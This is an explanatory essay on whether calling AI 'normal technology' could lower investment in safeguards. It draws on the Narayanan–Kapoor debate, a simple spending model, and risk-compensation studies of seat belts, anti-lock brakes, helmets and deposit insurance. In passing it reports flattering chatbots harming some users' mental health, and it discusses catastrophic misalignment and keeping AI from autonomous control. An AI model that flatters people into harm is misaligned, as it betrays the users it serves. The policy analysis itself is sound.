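# Complacency and risk compensation from reassuring descriptions of AI risk

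## What "AI is normal technology" claims, and how reassurance could undermine it

The normal technology thesis is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, which people can and should keep under control. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, proposed it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They were arguing against the view that AI will soon become superintelligent (far more capable than any human) and may slip out of human control.

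Someone who accepts the thesis has less to fear from AI than someone who expects AI to escape human control, and may also do less about it. Older technologies became tolerably safe only after people had paid for inspectors, standards, research and repairs. If officials and company directors cut such spending, or never start it, because they hear that AI is ordinary, the reassurance makes the predicted safety less likely.

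Safeguard investment means the money, staff, rules and attention devoted to preventing or limiting harm. A reassuring framing describes a risk as ordinary or manageable, but does not reduce the risk by itself. A sign that reads "shallow water", for example, is a framing and does not replace a safeguard such as a lifeguard.

### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They argue that AI is a tool, that its economic effects will take decades to arrive, and that people should keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. The worry about reassurance is mostly that a listener, such as a minister, could accept the prediction because it is comforting and ignore the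 prescription.

The prediction depends on the delay between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model behind today's chatbots. Companies then build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use them, and use spreads as organisations rearrange their work and legislatures change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electrification. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole layout of their factories.

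Safety is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these still used simple statistical methods that were several decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety concerns already strongly limit how fast AI is adopted for the most consequential tasks, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce these limits. Their forecast of slow, manageable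 change therefore depends on safeguards, and would change if the regulators were removed.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls this forecast the "median outcome" and attaches no probabilities to it. A median is the middle of a range of outcomes, and safeguards are meant for the bad end of that range. Someone can believe both that AI will most likely follow an ordinary course and that it has a one-in-ten chance of causing disaster, just as a homeowner who expects no fire this year still buys insurance. A reader who mistakes the median for the whole range will prepare too little, though the paper never recommends doing so.

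The thesis does lower the estimate of one danger, catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes catastrophe by acting against the intent of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could resolve the uncertainty. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They give more weight to inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press, which people and organisations can cause by using AI for their own ends, even if the AI is not misaligned. The thesis therefore shifts worry to other dangers as well as reducing it, and whether investment in safeguards falls will depend partly on which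 danger they address.

### The safeguards inside the forecast

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends many policies, and following them would cost money. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on resilience, which means building the capacity to withstand and recover from harm before it occurs. They want governments to fund more research on AI risks, hire technical experts and set up early-warning systems. They would require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent and firms to report harmful incidents, and would protect whistleblowers and independent researchers by law. They think these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also recommend more contentious measures, including open release of models, more competition among developers and several regulators instead of one. These would help if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, but could make a superintelligent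 system harder to control if not. They advise policymakers to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive advice is to put defences downstream of the model. A language model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketing department or a fraudster will send it, so training the model to refuse bad requests offers little protection against a determined attacker. They would rather strengthen email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. By the same reasoning, they favour screening purchases of what a biological weapon requires, and using AI to help find and repair software flaws before hackers find them.

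"AI as Normal Technology" argues that in many cases the market will penalize firms for unsafe AI, because a company whose AI keeps failing loses customers. Its example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold a self-driving unit notorious for its lax safety culture. But the paper also lists industries in which the market failed to make firms safe until they were regulated: American garment factories, which had deadly fires, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Firms in those industries competed by skimping on safety because others bore the cost, and they stopped once regulation made them bear it themselves. Social media is the paper's example of a case that went badly, because harm from a recommendation algorithm is hard to trace to its source and regulators moved slowly. The paper expects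 some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether governments in a contest between great powers might tolerate accidents at home for the sake of winning. They saw no sign of this in 2025, and added that people who work on AI safety should "keep up the pressure on policymakers" so that it stayed that way. On this point, their reassuring forecast depends on people who are still worried enough to apply that pressure, so complacency could undermine it.

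### The charge, the reply and the counter-charge

No prominent critic appears to have said outright that hearing the thesis will lead policymakers to spend less on safeguards. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) comes closest. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Its members disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor most about self-improvement, since they expect AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. Their objection to the category of speculative risk is more relevant to complacency. They recall a March 2020 column in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the early spread of Covid-19, with "base-raters", who trusted that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The group argues that setting a danger aside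 as speculative repeats the base-raters' mistake, because it treats deep uncertainty as proof of safety. They worry that the thesis amounts to asking policymakers to keep "ignoring black swans even harder", using Nassim Taleb's term for events that fall outside people's models.

That criticism is about bad advice. A charge of complacency also requires a claim about what people do after hearing the advice, and the group offers no evidence on that. Its members also describe Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", because the two camps want many of the same policies.

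The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful adopters, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the boldest adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly bypassing their institutions. In September 2025, in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association finding that about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two sides thus disagree about the present as well as the future. This matters for safeguards because, if institutions restrain adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, a regulator who relies in good faith on that restraint will do too little.

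In the same newsletter article, they responded to readers who found the title dismissive, writing that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". They wrote that powerful technologies have social effects nobody foresees, and gave as an example the harm that flattering chatbots had done to some users' mental health, which surprised most observers. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but they had kept "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as an exception to history. They also called the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", acknowledging that the good outcome depends on what people do.

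Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they argue that AI's effects will come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Some readers had apparently taken a claim about slow institutions to mean that AI capabilities had stalled. This is only their guess about their readers. Still, those readers seem to have come away with a more comforting message than the essay's, and even a careful argument could encourage complacency in this way.

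The essay also reached a large audience. The *New York Times* ran three opinion articles that discussed it in depth within a month, *The Economist* covered it, and Narayanan and Kapoor are now expanding it into a book. People in charge of AI strategy in various industries told the pair that the essay supported their existing views, which they had begun to doubt because of hype. Those conversations were mainly about the economy, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that readers can accept their economic argument without accepting their safety argument. The safety argument is the more reassuring one, since they write that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

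Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses". Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They doubt that governments could enforce it for long, since the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. If a society relies on nonproliferation alone, it has few other protections when that fails. And when many applications depend on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. On this account, people who fear AI can also become complacent, because they trust nonproliferation and neglect other protections.

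The AI Futures Project does not favour banning open models while leaving the large companies alone, but it doubts that dispersal helps a government respond faster. An official who wants to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for the questions that matter if AI is normal. The AI Futures Project disputes that these questions are neglected. It estimates that papers at major AI conferences on normal concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as safety research, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether effort has been redirected or lost.

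In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, after Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together to write it. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as intended, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving AI autonomous control of critical systems, and they supported mandatory disclosure of developers' safety measures, independent audits of AI systems, stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, and more expertise within governments. They also agreed that a rapid, secret gain in capabilities inside one company would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Finally, they agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper,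 would not be normal technology if someone built and deployed it within ten years.

The statement rules out one version of the complacency charge, because nobody who reads Narayanan and Kapoor in full could think they recommend doing little. If their thesis reduces investment in safeguards, it must do so through people who read only the headline or who wanted an excuse to invest less.

### The argument in steps

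With the content of the thesis in view, the argument that it undermines itself runs as follows.

1. AI will turn out to be ordinary only if people invest in safeguards.
2. How much they invest depends on how large they believe the risk to be.
3. A reassuring framing lowers the risk they believe in.
4. Therefore a reassuring framing lowers safeguard investment and makes the ordinary outcome less likely.

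The conclusion needs an unstated assumption as well: the investment that disappears would have bought safeguards that work.

Most of the support for the claim that an ordinary outcome requires investment comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, whose history of garment factories and steamboats is a history of regulation. The best reason to doubt the claim is the role they give the market. Where a product's failure ruins its maker, as they believe happened with self-driving cars, the maker will pay for safety regardless of what ministers think about AI in general.

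The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that investment follows perceived risk. Governments can neglect dangers they know about. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions the old complaint that they badly underinvest in preventing pandemics, which are a well-known danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor blame America's low investment in resilience on its government's poor capacity to legislate, fund and coordinate. If they are right, reassurance would do little to reduce that investment. The joint statement suggests something similar on a small scale, since its signatories disagree enormously about how dangerous AI will become but endorse many of the same safeguards. However, they are specialists who had thought about the matter for years. A busy official who has read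 one paragraph of briefing may rely far more on a general impression of the danger.

Whether a reassuring framing lowers perceived risk depends on what the listener already believed. Someone who feared extinction may relax, while someone who had dismissed the subject as science fiction may take it seriously for the first time after hearing two sober computer scientists discuss fraud, hospital software and power grids. Alarming descriptions can also lead to fewer safeguards if they fail to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor report that California's 2024 AI safety bill united its opponents, and that many of the scholars among them objected mainly because the justifications offered for it convinced only people who already shared its premises.

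Alarm about AI can also do harm when it succeeds in prompting action. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic measures against a superintelligence that never arrives would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and make the ordinary harms of AI worse. It cites nuclear power, where fear of accidents produced a backlash that most people think severely limited the technology. A fair test of reassurance therefore has to compare it with the alarm that might replace it, and cannot assume that the alternative is calm, accurate concern.

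### Complacency and its neighbours

Several things can happen when people come to feel safer, and writers on risk often run them together. Imagine a town beside a river.

Complacency means investing too little in safeguards because people believe the risk is lower than it is. For example, a town council hears that its river is ordinary and leaves the flood wall at its old height.

Risk compensation is taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. Suppose the council raises the flood wall, and families then build houses on low ground they used to avoid. The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels. If the higher wall would have prevented $100m of flood damage and the new houses add $30m, the offset is 30%, and the town is still better off with the higher wall. The wall does net harm only if the offset exceeds 100%.

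Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a householder with flood insurance might leave the boiler in the cellar, even knowing how likely a flood is, because the insurer would pay for part of the damage.

A self-defeating forecast becomes less likely to come true because people believe it. For example, a hydrologist predicts that a town will stay dry for ten years, the council cancels a new flood wall because of this, and the town floods in the sixth year. Pessimistic forecasts can also defeat themselves. If the hydrologist had predicted a flood, the council might have built the wall, the town would have stayed dry, and residents would have concluded that the hydrologist was incompetent.

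Critics of the normal technology thesis argue that its reassuring forecast could make people complacent and so make itself false. Evidence about flood walls and insurance is only indirectly relevant to this criticism. A flood wall holds back water, so people behind it have some reason to relax, while a reassuring description of the river gives them a reason only if it is true.

### What a wrong belief costs: an illustration

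A small model can show how much damage a mistaken belief might do. Its numbers are imaginary and estimate nothing about AI.

A planner decides how much to spend on safeguards, s, in billions of dollars. The planner believes that without safeguards a disaster has probability q, and a disaster would cost L. Every further billion cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, at a rate k, so that after spending s the planner believes the probability to be q·exp(−ks). The planner wants the smallest possible total of spending and expected loss:

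s + qL·exp(−ks)

One more dollar is worth spending for as long as it saves more than a dollar of expected loss. The saving from that dollar is kqL·exp(−ks), which shrinks as s grows, and it reaches exactly one dollar when

s = ln(kqL)/k

This holds if kqL exceeds 1. Otherwise, the first dollar spent saves at most a dollar, so the planner spends nothing. Let p be the true probability without safeguards, which may differ from the planner's belief. The actual remaining probability is p·exp(−ks), which equals p/(kqL) when s is positive.

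In this example, the loss is $1,000bn, the true probability is 10%, and k is 0.5 per billion dollars, so the first billion spent removes about 39% of the danger. The firm in the table bears only 5% of the loss, or $50bn.

| Who decides | Believed danger | Believed k | Spending | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10% (correct) | 0.5 (correct) | $7.8bn | 0.2% |
| Planner | 2% | 0.5 | $4.6bn | 1% |
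| Firm | 10% | 0.5 | $1.8bn | 4% |
| Firm | 2% | 0.5 | nothing | 10% |
| Planner | 10% | 0.005 | nothing | 10% |
| Planner | 10% | 1 | $4.6bn | 1% |

A planner who believes the danger is 2% spends about two-fifths less on safeguards than one who knows the true figure, and the remaining danger is five times as high. The total cost of safeguards and expected losses rises from $9.8bn to $14.6bn. The mistaken planner does not notice, because each planner stops spending when the danger appears to have fallen to 0.2%. This kind of complacency does not feel like neglect, because the planner has spent billions and believes the job is done.

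The firm does worse because it would bear only a twentieth of the loss. It spends far too little on safeguards even when it knows the true probability, and it spends nothing if it believes the probability is below 4%. Reassurance therefore does the most harm where moral hazard has already weakened safeguards, because it can remove those that remain. Liability or regulation would help more than telling such a firm the correct probability, since a firm that had to bear the whole loss would behave like the planner.

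Despair can stop spending just as complacency can. A planner who knows that the danger is 10% but thinks that safeguards barely work (a k of 0.005) also spends nothing. Persuading this planner that ordinary controls do reduce the danger would raise spending by $7.8bn. Narayanan and Kapoor combine that hopeful message with doubts about superintelligence, so their essay could raise one reader's spending and lower another's. But too much confidence in safeguards also lowers spending. The planner in the last row judges the danger correctly but thinks the safeguards are twice as effective as they are. This planner spends $4.6bn and leaves a danger of 1%, exactly as the planner who believes the danger is 2% does. Anyone who hears that control of AI is not particularly hard could make this error without underestimating AI.

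A fall in spending does not by itself prove that anyone is less safe, because reassurance could also steer effort to better safeguards. In the model, suppose an alarmed planner, who rightly puts the danger at 10%, knows only weak safeguards with a k of 0.1. That planner spends $23bn and leaves a danger of 1%. The planner who believes the danger is 2% reaches the same 1% for $4.6bn by using safeguards five times as effective.

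Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this illustration. They hold that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from, and that forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude. But the illustration requires only that people who set budgets act as though they had some probability in mind. A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes spending follows belief. It shows how large the effect would be if that assumption held, so it is not evidence for the assumption. It also treats safeguards only as a way to make disaster less likely, although much of resilience consists of limiting the damage when disaster happens.

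### What to ask of a case

Evidence has to come from cases where someone described a danger as manageable and others then had to decide how much to spend on it. A case supports the argument only if it meets five conditions.

1. Was it a description or a protection? If people relaxed because of a real device, policy or guarantee, the episode concerns risk compensation or moral hazard, and they may have been safer on balance.
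2. Who decided? A calm public changes little if the engineers and regulators who control the budget remain worried. The reverse can be dangerous, and so can a decision-maker who would bear only a small part of the loss.
3. Did investment fall? Opinion polls cannot answer this. One needs budgets, staff numbers, rules or inspections, and some idea of what they would have been without the reassurance. Money may also have moved from one safeguard to another.
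4. Did belief cause the fall? Deadlines, lobbying and empty treasuries cut safety budgets too. Officials who have already decided to save money have every reason to adopt a soothing description afterwards, in which case the cut explains the belief.
5. Did the lost safeguard matter? It may have been useless, or too weak for the disaster that came. Where no disaster came the answer is harder still, because successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed.

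## Seat belts and deposit insurance: what protection does to caution

For half a century, researchers have studied drivers to learn whether people grow careless once something protects them. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the United States government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to install seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineers could estimate how many lives these devices would save if people kept driving as before, but the economist Sam Peltzman doubted that drivers' behavior would stay the same.

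### Peltzman's missing lives

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, assumed that a driver trades off staying alive against what he called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. In a safer car, each extra mile an hour adds less to the chance of dying, so the driver speeds up, just as people usually buy more of a thing when its price falls. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, points out that Peltzman's driver may trade away a little of the new safety or all of it, so only data can settle the size of the effect.

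Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how death rates before the safety rules had varied with alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a trend over time, then projected what the rates would have been afterwards without the rules. The rules appeared not to have reduced highway deaths at all. Deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased. One would expect this pattern if people drove more aggressively in better-protected cars, because features such as padded dashboards don't protect pedestrians.

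The result depends heavily on the projection. If the equation predicts too few deaths for the years after the rules, useful devices will seem to have had no effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures, while other researchers had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and accounted for more factors, including car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer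 data and found little or no offset.

Robertson had meanwhile studied the question without using a projection. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for each vehicle's type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

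### Calculating the offset

The dispute is about a quantity. Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads and that a new device would cut deaths by 40% if nobody drove differently. The expected saving is 400 lives. If riskier driving then costs 100 lives, the offset is 100/400, or 25%, and the device saves 300 lives, which is a cut of 30%. In general:

actual benefit = expected benefit × (1 − offset)

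Peltzman's finding amounts to an offset of about 100%, and Crandall and Graham's to one well below that. The formula counts all deaths equally, though in this example the 100 people killed by riskier driving may well be cyclists who gained nothing from the device.

When a device saves fewer lives than engineers predicted, riskier behaviour may explain only part of the shortfall, or none of it. The engineers may have been too optimistic, or many people may not have used the device properly. To show an offset, a researcher has to find the riskier behaviour, or at least the harm it does to people whom the device does not protect.

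### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman and predicted an offset of practically 100% for almost every safety measure. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk they are willing to accept, and that they change their behavior when the risk they perceive differs from it. A driver whose car feels safer than this target requires speeds up until it feels as dangerous as before. In this theory, better brakes or wider roads have no lasting effect on safety, which improves only if people accept less risk. Wilde proposed to lower their target by rewarding them for driving safely or without crashes, and punishing them for driving unsafely or crashing.

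Wilde's supporters usually cite Sweden, where traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head fell immediately and sharply, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year. In Wilde's interpretation, drivers overestimated the danger of the new arrangement, took great care, and relaxed as they got used to it. The episode is more directly relevant to reassurance than most road studies, because the main change was in how dangerous driving felt. It suggests that fear can make people safer temporarily. But one country's experience over one year is not enough to separate the effect of fear from the effects of everything else the authorities did to prepare for the switch.

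Critics complain that Wilde never explained how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. Without a measure, supporters can explain any fall in accidents after the fact by supposing that the target fell. Supporters can also point out that the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road and, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), allows that a safety measure may well reduce accidents per mile. If people drive 10% faster and die at the same rate per hour, deaths per mile fall by about 9%, so a fall in deaths per mile does not refute Wilde by itself. But traffic that moves 10% faster should be more dangerous to pedestrians, and researchers can look for that effect.

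### What seat-belt laws did

Seat-belt laws offer a good test of whether protection makes people less cautious. Pedestrians and cyclists do not wear belts, so a law can affect them only by changing how other people drive. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after a law takes effect.

Several studies found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose after seat belt laws. Vrolix describes a study of American states by Evans and Graham (1991), in which occupant deaths fell by about 8% after belt laws. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin (1986) found that Britain's 1983 law reduced casualties among car drivers by 23%, while deaths rose among pedestrians and cyclists. They left open the possibility that something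 other than the law had caused the rise.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), explain how some of the earlier evidence could mislead. They collected data on actual belt use in each American state between 1983 and 1997, a period in which every state except New Hampshire adopted a seat belt law. In a simple comparison, higher belt use went with more deaths among people outside cars, which looks like compensation, but also with more deaths inside cars. It is hard to believe that belts caused the deaths inside cars, since laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers who are in an accident. A likelier explanation is that people buckle up where driving is dangerous, so the danger raises both belt use and deaths.

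Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states. They then used only the changes in belt use that came from seat belt laws. Laws that let police stop a car solely because someone was unbelted raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. Because these increases came from legislation, a sudden rise in dangerous driving is unlikely to explain them. With this method, occupant deaths fell as belt use rose, and deaths among people outside cars showed no statistically significant change. A smaller set of accident data, from 17 states over six years, showed the same pattern.

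Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. The government's forecast was probably too high. If more reckless driving explained the whole gap, it would have to cancel 46% to 73% of the expected benefit. Driving that reckless should also have killed more pedestrians, and the data show no clear sign that it did.

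A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a small one. In one version of the analysis, Cohen and Einav's best estimate is that a 10% rise in belt use reduces deaths outside cars by 0.4%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2%. Roughly 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. At the worst end of the range, about 100 more pedestrians and cyclists would die and about 465 fewer people inside cars would, so the extra deaths would cancel about a fifth of the saving.

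*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had strengthened their laws. The stricter kind of law reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most of the estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But three of the four estimates that gave more populous states more weight linked a change from the weaker to the stricter law with more deaths outside cars, as Peltzman would expect. The evidence therefore allows for a modest offset, at least in some states, but makes a full one unlikely.

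Experiments suggest that such an offset might come from people who switch to wearing a belt, because people who have always worn one have nothing to compare it with. Janssen (1994), as reported by Vrolix, had habitual non-wearers drive 105 kilometres of Dutch motorway with a belt on, and they drove faster than they had without it. In a follow-up, new wearers were also more inclined to follow other cars closely. Streff and Geller (1988) put people in go-karts and found that those who drove first without a belt and then with one sped up significantly.

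### Anti-lock brakes and Munich taxis

The best support for Wilde's theory comes from a study of anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so that the car can still steer. Tests had shown clear advantages, but few cars had the brakes in the early 1980s, so Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, could randomly assign Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cabs with and without them. This avoided a problem in the belt studies, because cautious drivers could not choose the safer car.

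The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept less accurately to their lanes and more often forced someone to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl analysed a further year of the company's accidents and found that the two groups had about the same number, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more of theirs on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. The researchers' explanations included inattention from feeling safer and too much faith in the brakes under certain conditions.

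This comes close to a full offset, and the researchers observed the riskier driving directly. But taxi drivers are a special case, because they drive all day and quickly learn what their brakes can do, and a faster trip may leave time for another fare. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis on the airport road in Oslo. They found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front at 2.2 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for the others, which is ten metres closer at 60 kilometres an hour. Speeds did not differ, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own.

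Data on ordinary motorists are more mixed. Evans and Gerrish (1996), in Vrolix's account, studied two-car crashes in five American states. On wet roads, a car with anti-lock brakes was 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in hits from behind could occur without any carelessness, since a car that stops quickly will surprise a following driver with older brakes. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes ran into the car ahead more often, by about 23% with a wide margin of error, and the researchers suspected that their drivers were going faster or following too closely. TRL, a British transport research organisation, suggested a more physical reason for disappointing results. It found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that younger men may be better able to exert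 the force the brakes require, in which case some drivers may not have got the full benefit.

Cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front can reduce care in a different way. In a simulator study by Nilsson (1995) that Vrolix describes, drivers came upon a stationary queue, which the system could not detect. Those using the system braked too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it. They expected it to cope, rather than deciding to trade safety for speed. The researcher had told them that the system could not detect a stationary queue, but the warning did not help them recognise when this was happening.

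### Bicycle helmets

Opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets claim that a helmet makes its wearer reckless. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies relevant to this claim in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019). Eighteen found no support for it, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists. Helmets may encourage care, but cautious people are also more likely to buy them, so comparing wearers with non-wearers can hide some risk compensation, just as the simple seat belt comparisons exaggerated it. A more recent literature survey in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reports more mixed evidence, including one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster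 with a helmet on.

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a small experiment in which volunteers wore what they were told was an eye tracker, mounted on either a baseball cap or a bicycle helmet. They then did a laboratory task that posed no risk of head injury. Those in helmets took more risks and scored higher on a measure of sensation seeking. Gamble and Walker think the helmet brought safety to mind without the volunteers noticing. If so, a mere suggestion of safety can increase risk-taking even when there is no real protection to rely on, which makes the experiment relevant to reassurance. However, it was a single laboratory study of individuals, so it is weak evidence about how an institution would behave, such as a ministry deciding its budget.

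Sometimes one precaution leads to another. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who had to meet a safety target. Those who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more, without being asked. Drivers who were assigned the target met it too, but didn't take the extra precautions. Garza and colleagues believe the feeling of having chosen explains the difference.

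### When people compensate

Drivers seem to compensate a good deal for brakes and less for belts, and cyclists perhaps hardly at all for helmets. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described compensation as "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions to explain when people do this, which Vrolix sets out.

A safety measure can make people less cautious only if they notice it. Drivers notice improved brakes every time they stop at a red light, but they don't notice a steering column designed to collapse safely unless they crash.

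The measure also has to affect the person, whether by making a task physically easier or more awkward or by changing how dangerous it feels. Some people who know about a new device will not feel any safer, so they have no reason to change what they do.

People need a motive to take more risk. A taxi driver can earn more with the time saved by driving faster, but a commuter stuck in traffic gains little from braking late.

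Finally, the person must be free to behave differently. Motorists have plenty of freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely, but a worker whose machine will not start until the guard is closed has much less.

The conditions explain the difference between brakes and belts fairly well. Better brakes give constant feedback and let the driver go faster without feeling less in control, while a belt helps only in a crash, which most drivers rarely have. Vrolix notes that Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Airbags don't fit this pattern perfectly. They give no feedback either, but Peterson and Hoffer found that injury claims for cars with newly added airbags rose relative to those for other models.

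Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, added that people are more likely to relax about a danger if they were already taking care because of it. For example, widening a narrow road will make drivers speed up if they had been slowing down for it, but not if they had never slowed down. This condition is useful well beyond roads.

### Why insured depositors stop watching

A driver who compensates for a seat belt by driving less carefully risks his own life, but a bank can take risks with other people's money. Under deposit insurance, a fund or a government repays depositors if their bank fails, which gives depositors less reason to object to those risks and the insurer more.

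Suppose a bank's owners put up $5m and its depositors $95m. The bank can lend the money safely or put it into a venture that is equally likely to gain $20m or lose $25m. On average, the venture loses $2.5m. But the owners would keep the whole gain and can lose no more than their $5m, so they would gain $7.5m on average. The depositors would bear the other $20m of the loss.

Depositors without insurance who understand this will ask for higher interest or take their money elsewhere, and the risk of losing them restrains the bank. Economists call this market discipline. Once a fund guarantees the deposits, a saver has no reason to read the bank's accounts and may as well choose whichever bank pays most. A reckless bank can then draw deposits away from careful ones. This is moral hazard rather than complacency, because the saver may know that the bank is shaky.

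However, deposit insurance also prevents panics. Without it, a rumour can destroy a sound bank, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once and each depositor wants to withdraw before the others. Insured depositors have no reason to rush. Insurance makes banking safer overall only if the panics it prevents would have done more damage than the recklessness it permits.

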